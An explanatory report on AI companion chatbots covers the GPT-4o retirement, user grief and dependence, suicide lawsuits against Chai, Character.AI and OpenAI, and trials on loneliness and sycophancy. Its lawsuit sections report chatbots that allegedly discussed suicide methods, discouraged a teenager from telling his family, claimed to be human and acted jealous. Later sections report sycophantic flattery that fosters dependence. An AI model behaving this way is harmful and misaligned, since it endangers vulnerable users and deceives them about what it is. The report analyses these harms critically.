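In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI had built their partners on GPT-4o. One wrote that they were grieving because their companions were "nothing like themselves" on the new model. Another said that GPT-5 had told them it was not the same being and would not pretend to be. After users protested, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

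On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving most users 15 days' notice. Business and education customers could keep using it in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, and developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface.

OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative work and preferred the model's warmth. It said it was retiring the model because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had better personalities and more settings for tone, and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Retiring it would also let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

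The 0.1 per cent figure understates GPT-4o's use among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. It also represents 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that the company withdrew GPT-5.1, the promised better replacement, on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o.

Emotional attachment was one of several reasons users gave for keeping GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest. Emotional attachment appears in 402 of them, or 27 per cent. Other users had spent months learning the model's quirks and building their work around it, and complained that its sudden removal had damaged their business. Many objected above all to losing the choice of model, including one who wrote, "I want to be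 able to pick who I talk to."

*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar pleas in Japanese and English, including one from a user who had cried all morning. In a much larger set of protest posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) counts 5,566 posts about users' rights and the governance of AI, roughly a tenth of those it could classify. It also identifies a separate group of complaints about notice periods, how quickly models were retired and whether the replacement was ready.

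OpenAI could reasonably say that it could not keep every old model in ChatGPT forever. Its tone settings partly helped people who missed the old model's warmth, but probably not those who felt they had lost a particular person. The old model also had a reputation for flattering its users, so some of what they wanted back may have been bad for them. OpenAI did not give that as a reason for retiring it.

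### Does grief prove dependence?

Laestadius and colleagues treat anxiety at separation as a sign of emotional dependence, and partly for this reason they consider the bonds harmful. On this view, someone who cries all morning over a software update relied on the software too much.

People also grieve for good friends and dogs, so distress at losing a chatbot doesn't show that the attachment was harmful. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn various losses. Replika averaged 64 out of 100, a favourite brand 47 and a pet 75. The higher score for pets doesn't imply that pets are bad for their owners.

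The experiment with the cold companion gives another reason for doubt. It randomly assigned who could return to the old version, so the two groups should have been about equally dependent, yet one group expected to mourn 12 points less. Distress therefore depends partly on how the company makes the change.

But the reply does not show that the bonds were healthy, which depends on how people lived while they had the companion. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI with borderline personality disorder wrote that talking to the chatbot gave them energy for their human friends, and that they could live without it. This person would probably grieve if the chatbot disappeared, but does not sound dependent. Another member had applied for 13-hour shifts to pay for renewed access to GPT-4o, which is much more worrying.

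*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes a case that separates grief from dependence more clearly. A married father noticed that he was spending more and more time in a fantasy world with a chatbot knight, and he deleted the app. He then felt empty and broken. He was grieving because he had ended a bond that he had judged to be harmful.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a language model to find posts about endings among 307,717 posts from five forums, and read roughly 800 closely. Users who thought a change was reversible often kept trying to repair the companion. One user repeatedly loaded old conversations into it, watched "her" fail each time, and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop". Wanting to stop and being unable to is better evidence of dependence than crying is.

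People who had ended the relationship themselves seemed to reach closure more easily. Choosing the ending may not have been the cause, since those who managed to leave were probably less dependent to begin with.

It is also hard to count dependent users from forum posts. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that users acknowledged emotional dependence in 9.5 per cent of the posts studied, and described a clear net benefit in 25.4 per cent and a net harm in 3.0 per cent. The study used the most popular posts on a supportive forum, which may well over-represent the happiest stories.

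### What a maker could owe its users

A sudden loss hurts both healthy and dependent users, and dependent users need a careful ending more. So a company can't excuse an abrupt change by saying that its users should never have become so attached. The table below compares six changes.

| Change | Time to prepare | What users could keep or recover |
|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | None | The old version after seven weeks, if they had joined before February |
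| Soulmate, 2023 | At least a few days | Copies they made themselves in other apps |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | The model itself, if they paid |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | Their conversations, continued by newer models |
| Qwen, July 2026 | None once new rules took effect | No transfer period |
| Doubao, July 2026 | Three months | A transfer to a sister app |

The last two are Chinese chatbots. Their owners, Alibaba and ByteDance, closed the chatbots' companion features on 15 July 2026, when rules against inducing emotional dependence took effect.

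Giving notice is the least demanding of the possible duties. It allows people to say goodbye, save what they want and arrange other support. A company may have good reason to skip it when there is immediate danger, and Luka could argue that without age checks it could protect children only by removing sexual content for everyone. That would justify acting quickly, but not failing to explain the change the same day. OpenAI had no comparable emergency in August 2025. Scatter Lab had suspended Iruda just as abruptly.

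Users could also have a right to export their data. The Garante required Luka to give Italians an easy way to obtain theirs, but old chats alone cannot fully recreate a companion, because much of its manner comes from the model, which the company keeps. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* describes a student, Li, who had talked to a Doubao character for more than five hours a day. She built similar characters on other platforms, but none of them felt right. Another user moved her characters to the sister app but soon gave up because it had advertisements and the characters kept slipping out of role.

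Export can also prolong the pain, as it did for the person who kept reloading old conversations. A woman named Chen had exchanged over 35,000 messages with a Doubao character modelled on her former boyfriend. She said it had made her cling to the past, yet after the shutdown she paid to create another one elsewhere. Withholding people's own conversations for this reason would be patronising, but a company that offers an export should explain that a copy may not behave like the original, and should not advertise the transfer as a way to keep the same companion.

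A company could withdraw an old version gradually by running it beside the new one until an announced date, perhaps for existing users only. The experiment with the cold companion suggests that this would reduce distress, although it tested a permanent option to return to the old version, not a temporary one. GPT-4o's return gave subscribers about six more months of access, but they learned the end date only in the last 15 days, so they could not use most of that time to prepare.

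Poonsiriwong and colleagues go further and propose that companions have planned endings. In their prototypes, a chatbot that looks like a cloud suggests ending the relationship once the user has made progress with people, reviews what the user has learned and says clearly that it was never a person. The researchers offer these designs to start a discussion and do not claim to have shown that the designs help. A farewell in the companion's own voice might comfort some users but strengthen others' belief that someone is dying. A dated message from the company would be less moving, and probably safer until somebody has tested both.

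These duties are harder to meet for a small company that is running out of money, because it may not be able to keep its servers on for another three months. But it can build an export tool when it launches the app, before anyone has become attached.

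## Deaths, lawsuits and the question of cause

The most serious accusation against companion chatbots is that they have contributed to users' suicides. The Belgian press reported the first widely known case in 2023, and since 2024 families in the United States have sued companies over other deaths. Most of the published detail comes from relatives and their lawyers, and companies have admitted very little of it. As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have reached a verdict in any of the death cases.

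### The Belgian case

In March 2023 the newspaper La Libre reported the death of a Belgian health researcher in his thirties, a father of two whom it called Pierre. He had become extremely anxious about climate change, and in his last six weeks he confided in a character on the app Chai. The character happened to have the same name as Weizenbaum's ELIZA. His widow believed he would still be alive without those conversations. In the messages she shared, the character acted jealous of her and did little to discourage his suicidal thoughts.

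Chai's founders said they had since added a notice directing distressed users to help. One of them told Vice that the company itself had adjusted its open-source model to be more emotional, fun and engaging. This is an admission about the chatbot's design and does not establish what caused Pierre's death. No court seems to have examined the case.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies, maker of the character-chat app Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired them that August as part of a $2.7 billion deal. Her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) opens by accusing AI developers of deliberately giving their systems human qualities to blur the line between fiction and reality.

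The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarises her account. Setzer downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was still rated for ages 12 and over. He mostly talked to characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them and could not go a day without it. That character asked him to stay faithful and to ignore other women's interest in him. Another took part in sexual role-play with him. He became withdrawn, left his school basketball team and did worse in class. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and thought social media was to blame.

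His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found the phone and told the character that he would come home to it. The character urged him to do so. He died soon afterwards.

Neither Setzer nor the chatbot mentioned death in their last exchange, and the program could have processed it as part of the story. In an earlier conversation, Setzer had promised the character that he would keep living so that they could be together again. The messages are strong evidence of his attachment, but weaker evidence of how it affected his wish to live.

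The court did not decide whether the allegations were true. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a suit at the start, the judge assumes they are true and considers whether the law would then offer a remedy. The parties settled before trial, so the plaintiff never had to prove them.

### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began confiding in it, much like the adults whose bonds with ChatGPT grew out of practical tasks. The parents allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him, offered to help write a note and discouraged him from letting his family see his distress. According to their complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. They also allege that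 OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

On the day of the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. This admission concerned the system in general, but it matters here because attached users have long conversations. In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing the death. It said that Adam Raine had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to work.

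OpenAI also objected that the complaint quoted the chats selectively. It gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, so the public can't check whose selection is more misleading.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Garcia's lawyers relied on several legal theories, and later plaintiffs have used similar ones. The table gives the four main theories in simplified form, since the details vary by state.

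| Theory | What the plaintiff must prove | Example with a companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The app is a product, its design made it unreasonably dangerous, and the design caused the harm | A character continues a romantic story when a child mentions suicide |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a danger and did not warn of it adequately, and a warning would have prevented the harm | Parents think the app is harmless entertainment |
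| Negligence | The company owed the user a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable company would be, and so caused the harm | The company expects suicidal users but never tests how the chatbot answers them |
| Unfair or deceptive practice | The company misled consumers or treated them unfairly | The company advertises the chatbot as safe for teenagers despite evidence that it isn't |

Defective design claims appeal to plaintiffs because they usually fall under strict liability, so plaintiffs don't have to prove that the company was careless. Depending on the state, a judge or jury considers whether the app itself was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or whether its risks outweighed its benefits when a safer design was available. A safer companion chatbot might check users' ages, limit sessions or drop the persona when someone talks about suicide. The plaintiff must also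 show that the safer design would probably have prevented the death.

Warnings may help even though few people read them. Setzer's therapist was looking for the cause of his decline and did not know about the app. If his parents had received a clear warning that some children become dependent on such characters, they might have mentioned the app, and the therapist could have treated a different problem.

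A negligence claim focuses on the company's conduct, so internal emails and test results matter much more. A deception claim concerns what the company told people. A private plaintiff must normally show that the deception caused a loss, while a state can often seek penalties without proving that it caused any particular user's death.

### Product or speech

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss Garcia's suit, arguing that its app was not a product and that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred all her claims.

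If chatbot output has the same legal protection as a novel or a film, a family will rarely win damages over it. American courts have long refused to make publishers pay when someone dies after reading, watching or playing something. In 1989, for example, a federal court in Kentucky rejected a mother's suit against the maker of the game Dungeons & Dragons over her son's suicide. If the law instead treats the app as a product, like a car, its maker can be liable for a dangerous design even if it took reasonable care.

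On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech, as earlier courts had let a beer seller defend its customers' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games and to people on social media, both of which have First Amendment protection. She said the question was how they were similar, and that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model count as speech. She left the matter open for later evidence.

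The judge did decide that the app was a product, but only where the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

The line between a design defect and an idea is clear for some features. A missing age check is a defect whatever the characters talk about, while a character's opinion about politics is an idea. Other features are harder to classify because a chatbot's design largely consists of what shapes its words. Garcia complained that characters insisted they were real people, which is both something they said and a result of how the company built them. Courts would draw the line better if they asked whether the company could have fixed the problem without banning a viewpoint. For example, a company can stop its characters from telling a 14-year-old that they are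 human without suppressing anyone's ideas.

Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge let most of the suit proceed, dismissing only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. The judge also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI originated at Google, that Google supplied the computing power it needed, and that Google's staff had researched the dangers. The judge held that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable both as the maker of a component and for knowingly assisting Character Technologies.

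*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by the American free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory" and points out that the same defence had defeated similar claims against other media for decades. The criticism is fair, since the judge said little about what would make generated words speech. But the ruling was preliminary, and she faulted the company for not making that argument. Eric Goldman, a law professor, warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this might give plaintiffs false hope. One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and because the case settled, no higher court will review it.

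### Settlements and a bankruptcy

In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The parties did not publish the terms. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it wants to avoid the cost of a trial and the publicity of having a dead boy's messages read in court. The settlements therefore do not establish whether the app caused the deaths.

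Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It told the court that high costs, "potential litigation related liabilities" and dealings with regulators had left it without enough cash (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). The lawsuits were evidently part of the reason, but the service was expensive to run anyway and competed with much larger companies.

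The winning bids for Character.ai came to about $52 million. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition will take over the platform for more than $32 million, and that Disney will pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. The court still has to approve the sales at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

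The sale matters to families who have not settled because the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, the new owner would not normally have to pay for harm that occurred before the sale, and the families would have to share what remains with other creditors. The bankruptcy also normally halts lawsuits against the company. Google is not bankrupt, so the ruling that it could be liable may be more useful to future plaintiffs than the ruling against the start-up. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, dozens of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They reserved the right to object but did not yet oppose a sale.

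### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight separate suits, filed in eight state courts by the same outside lawyers and with long identical passages. People often refer to them as one suit. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June.

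The states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming, especially to parents, that ChatGPT was safe. They allege that the chatbot has encouraged suicide and violence, reinforced delusions and given dangerous medical advice. They also allege that OpenAI was trying to make people dependent, citing the models' sycophancy (their tendency to flatter or agree with users) and their imitation of human feelings. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of posing as children's "fake friend", as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports.

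The suits rest on consumer protection law, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), so the states avoid much of the difficulty a bereaved family faces in proving cause. If they prove that OpenAI knew of serious risks and told parents the product was safe, they could win penalties without showing that any particular teenager would otherwise have lived. Their claims about dependence will be harder to prove, because a chatbot's warm manner is not in itself a false statement.

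The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works, and some also want limits on the development of self-improving AI. OpenAI has conceded only that no system can be perfect. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company had introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

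Private suits also continue. In the same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that also represented Garcia, announced new cases against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. A California coordination proceeding now handles many of the group's earlier cases together. In Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, a North Carolina couple allege that Google's Gemini drew their 13-year-old daughter into a dangerous obsession on her school laptop.

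### What one case can show

A chat log is unusually good evidence of what happened between a person and a chatbot. It can show whether the person disclosed a plan, how the program answered and whether a safeguard worked. Company records can show what the developers knew. Using both, a court could find that a chatbot behaved dangerously towards a particular person, and even that its replies probably contributed to that person's death.

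A court could find that the chatbot caused the death only by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Suicide usually has several causes. Pierre was in despair about the climate, and OpenAI has pointed to Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts. In Setzer's case, the order of events fits more than one explanation. According to the complaint, he declined after he downloaded the app, which suggests that the app made him ill. But mood disorders often begin in adolescence, and he might have turned to a fictional companion because he was already becoming ill.

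A user's earlier illness doesn't automatically clear a company of liability, because the law does not require the chatbot to be the only cause of harm. In general, a defendant who makes a vulnerable person worse is liable for the result. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes one such suit, in which the plaintiff says that he already had bipolar disorder and that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions. Courts have traditionally hesitated to hold others responsible for a suicide, which they often treat as the person's own act, but they make exceptions when the defendant had a duty to prevent it.

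A lawsuit also can't show how often such harm occurs, because lawyers choose the worst conversations they can find, just as companies choose their most grateful users. The accounts of students who said Replika had kept them from attempting suicide are the same kind of evidence, but they suggest the opposite effect.

### Deaths to expect with no effect at all

Some people who use a popular chatbot will die by suicide even if the chatbot has no influence on anyone. Suppose, hypothetically, that an app has 20 million users, that people like them die by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 each year, and that the app changes nothing. The expected number of deaths among its users in a year is

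20,000,000 × 10 / 100,000 = 2,000.

If 30 per cent of users open the app on any given day, regardless of how they feel, about 600 of those 2,000 people, or between one and two a day, will have used it on the day they died. Some will have written about their despair, because people tell a confidant what is on their mind. Reporters and lawyers could therefore find many harrowing last conversations even if the chatbot had harmed nobody.

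Now suppose that the app raises the risk by 10 per cent. There would be 2,200 deaths, 200 of them because of the app. With no other information about a particular death, the chance that the app was responsible would be

200 / 2,200 ≈ 9 per cent.

If users of the app have R times the risk of death they would have had without it, the chance that the app caused a given user's death is (R − 1) / R. American civil courts ask whether something is more likely than not, and the chance is above 50 per cent only when R is greater than 2. Some courts have used this reasoning in cases about drugs and chemicals. The figure is a starting point when nothing else is known, and a chat log can change it a great deal. The estimate should fall if the chatbot urged the user to call a friend, and rise if it argued against telling anyone.

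If about 2,000 users would normally die each year, chance would typically move the total by only about 45 either way (the square root of 2,000), so an extra 200 deaths would be too many to put down to chance. But researchers could identify those deaths as extra only if they knew the users' normal death rate to within a few per cent. Lonely or depressed people may be more likely to use such an app, and that alone could raise the total by 10 per cent. Controlled trials can test whether an app makes people lonely or dependent or whether such people are more likely to use it, but deaths are too rare for a trial of ordinary size to settle the same question.

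The total could also stay the same despite serious harm. If the same app prevented 200 suicides and caused 200 others, there would still be 2,000 deaths. The company could truthfully say that its users died by suicide no more often than other people, even though 200 families had lost someone because of the app. So a reassuring average wouldn't refute a family's evidence that a chatbot encouraged their child's suicide.

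### What the companies changed

After the lawsuits began, Character.AI added pop-ups that directed users to mental health resources. In October 2025 it announced that people under 18 would no longer be able to have open-ended conversations with its characters and could only make things such as one-time stories and videos. The ban would take effect in about four weeks, and until then their conversations would be limited, at first to two hours a day. The company also said it would introduce new age checks. The bankruptcy sale goes further, because it excludes the accounts and data of users under 18.

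Meetali Jain, who leads Tech Justice Law, welcomed the restriction but thought it should have been in place from the start. She asked how the age checks would work, and what would happen to young people who depended on the characters and would now lose them. The second question is serious, given how adults reacted when Replika changed. Four weeks was more notice than most of those adults got, but a dependent 14-year-old probably also needs support, such as an adult who knows what is happening.

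OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. The states reply that some of its guardrails are easy to get around, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Parental controls also help only if parents know they are needed, and the Raines thought their son was using ChatGPT for homework.

American rules of evidence generally prevent plaintiffs from using such safety changes, made after an injury, to prove that a company was at fault, because companies might otherwise avoid making them. Plaintiffs may still use the changes to show that a safer design was possible if the company denies it. Character.AI would find that hard to deny, since it kept operating for almost a year after it stopped minors from chatting.

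## What controlled trials and surveys found about loneliness and dependence

Loneliness, unlike suicide, is common enough to study in an experiment with a few hundred people. The early experiments by De Freitas and colleagues lasted a week at most. Since 2025, researchers have run trials lasting two to six weeks, and others have surveyed the same users a year apart.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a kind of conversation. Some people could talk about anything, some received a personal topic every day, such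 as what they were most grateful for, and some received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. There were nine groups of about 109 people each.

The researchers used four questionnaires:

- Loneliness, from 1 to 4, covered feelings of isolation.
- Socialising, from 0 to 5, covered contact with family and friends.
- Emotional dependence, from 1 to 5, covered distress at being apart from the chatbot and a sense of needing it.
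- Problematic use, from 1 to 5, covered compulsive use with bad effects on the rest of life.

Neither the mode nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. The first version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, however, reported in March 2025 that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, and that people given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything.

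Those earlier results came from comparisons that adjusted for how many minutes people spent with ChatGPT. That adjustment is risky because the mode itself affected the minutes. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day and the engaging-voice group 6.16. At six minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares text users who were keener than most of their group with typical users of the engaging voice, which undoes part of the randomisation.

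Over the four weeks, average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the groups. Like the Korean student study, this trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues accept that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The trial also provides little evidence about heavy companion use. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and 71.5 per cent had never used a companion chatbot. After the first week the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45, close to the bottom of the scale.

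### Why heavier use is a different kind of result

People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse scores on all four measures at the end. They were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more dependence and problematic use. The March version estimated this with an equation of the following form, shown here for loneliness:

loneliness at week 4 = a + b × (loneliness at the start) + c × (daily minutes) + other terms

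The other terms include age, gender and assigned group. A positive c means that, among people who started out equally lonely, those who used ChatGPT more tended to finish lonelier.

The researchers randomly assigned the mode and topic, but participants decided how long to continue after the first five minutes. A woman whose partner moves out in the second week, for example, might talk to ChatGPT for 20 minutes a night and be much lonelier by week 4, even if the chatbot caused none of that loneliness. Adjusting for her loneliness score from the first day wouldn't correct for this, because her partner was still there. To measure the effect of the extra minutes, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to use the chatbot for five minutes and others for half an hour. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that Fang warned against concluding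 that heavier use necessarily leads to harm.

The trial offers a weak test of whether spending more time with a chatbot makes people lonelier. The engaging voice led people to use the chatbot almost two minutes a day longer than text did. If the extra time made people lonelier, that group should have ended up slightly lonelier, but the researchers detected no such difference. However, two minutes is very little, and a pleasant voice might have offset a small harm.

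The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked at ordinary use of ChatGPT. The researchers used a language model to check more than 3 million conversations for 25 signs of emotional involvement, such as the assistant calling the user "honey" or another pet name, so that no human had to read them. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages on at least one day.

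Most conversations were neutral or about tasks, and a small group of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Power users' conversations generally showed more signs of emotional engagement. In a survey with 4,076 responses, however, power users differed only slightly from other users. They were a little more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would distress them, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend.

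Averages across all ChatGPT users will therefore mostly describe people with no emotional involvement in it. These data can't show whether the involved minority were harmed, because the software detected affectionate or needy language but had no information about the rest of a person's life. OpenAI staff also worked on both papers, although the results weren't especially flattering to the company.

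### Changing how much a chatbot seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomised the chatbot's manner itself. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which determine the words it produces next. The researchers found a list of numbers, called a steering vector, that pushed the model towards seeking a relationship. It joked more, expressed emotions, claimed experiences it had never had, confided in the user and showed an interest in them. If h stands for the model's internal numbers and v for the steering vector, the adjusted model used

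h′ = h + λv.

The researchers used a setting called λ to control how warm and personal the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, was. At 0 it behaved as usual, at +1 it was as warm and personal as the experiment allowed, and at −1 it was cold and formal. There were five versions, spaced half a point apart from −1 to +1. The researchers used λ rather than written instructions because users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions and "fairly warm" is hard to specify. In a check with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and its replies stayed about as coherent.

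In the main trial, 2,028 British adults were randomly assigned to talk to one of the five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or politics, with a model that either could or could not draw on their earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

Kirk and colleagues borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. A person may also like or want an experience that does them no good. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. The first six rows use 100-point scales, and the last two are in standard deviations (SD).

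| Outcome | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Mood just after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

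People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, and rose faster with the warm versions. People also felt less understood over time.

Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. It also occurred with the cold versions, so the end of a daily routine may explain some of it. At the end, 44 per cent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The odds of doing so were twice as high as among people who had used it only once, but participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

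More warmth did not always produce more attachment. Liking, sadness at parting and interest in future companionship all peaked around λ = 0.5 and were lower for the warmest version. The researchers measured the median model released in 2025 at a λ of about 0.28 and found that newer models were scoring higher. Memory of earlier chats made surprisingly little difference to most outcomes.

Kirk and colleagues also classed 23 per cent of participants as wanting the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. About a quarter would fall into this group if wanting and liking each went up or down at random, so the comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. When people who discussed personal topics with a warm version were compared with people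 who discussed politics with a cold one, the difference was one in 11. Neither figure is a rate of addiction, since people could show the pattern without neglecting anything or failing to stop.

The health finding is the most solid. The plausible range for warmth's effect on emotional health was −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so even a small benefit or harm is unlikely. Over four weeks, a warmer chatbot did people no more good than a colder one. People who discussed personal matters were 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed politics, a tiny difference. But everyone used a chatbot, so these comparisons can't show whether using one at all had an effect. The participants were also a cross-section of adults, few of whom had been looking for a companion.

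### Trials with other comparisons

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 Americans spend at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks on either Replika or word games such as Wordle, and checked screenshots to make sure they did. Among the 155 who finished, loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups.

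This was a small trial. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the smallest difference it had a good (80 per cent) chance of detecting was roughly

2.8 × √(1/78 + 1/77) ≈ 0.45 standard deviations.

Loneliness fell by 0.14 in the Korean student study, and Guingrich and Graziano could have missed an effect of that size from Replika, in either direction. They did find that Replika users felt more in need of company and support than word-game players after one and two weeks (about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a five-point scale), perhaps because talking to a chatbot reminds people that they would like to talk to someone. The difference had disappeared by the end of the study.

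UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia spent two weeks texting a fellow student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among students who texted a person and 2 per cent among those who used the chatbot. The journal did as well as the chatbot. New students may gain more than most people from meeting someone who could become a friend on campus. People who are housebound or work nights may not have that option.

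*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also cites a six-week study with a positive result. College students given a wellness-oriented companion app improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who did not get the app. An app designed to support well-being may do more good than one designed for company, and this study ran longer than the other trials. Researchers are also more likely to find a benefit when they compare an app with no intervention than when they compare it with journaling.

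In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot changes how people feel about their human relationships. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day or had no chatbot. One version of the chatbot always supported the user's view, another stayed neutral and a third argued back. People with the agreeable version rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, but they spent just as much time with others.

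A likely reason is that the agreeable chatbot set a new standard. People who used the neutral version felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, while the gap for those who used the agreeable version was 0.13. Both groups used a chatbot, so these comparisons measure only the effect of flattery. A difference of a fifth of a point is small, but it appeared within three weeks, with a program that kept no record of earlier conversations.

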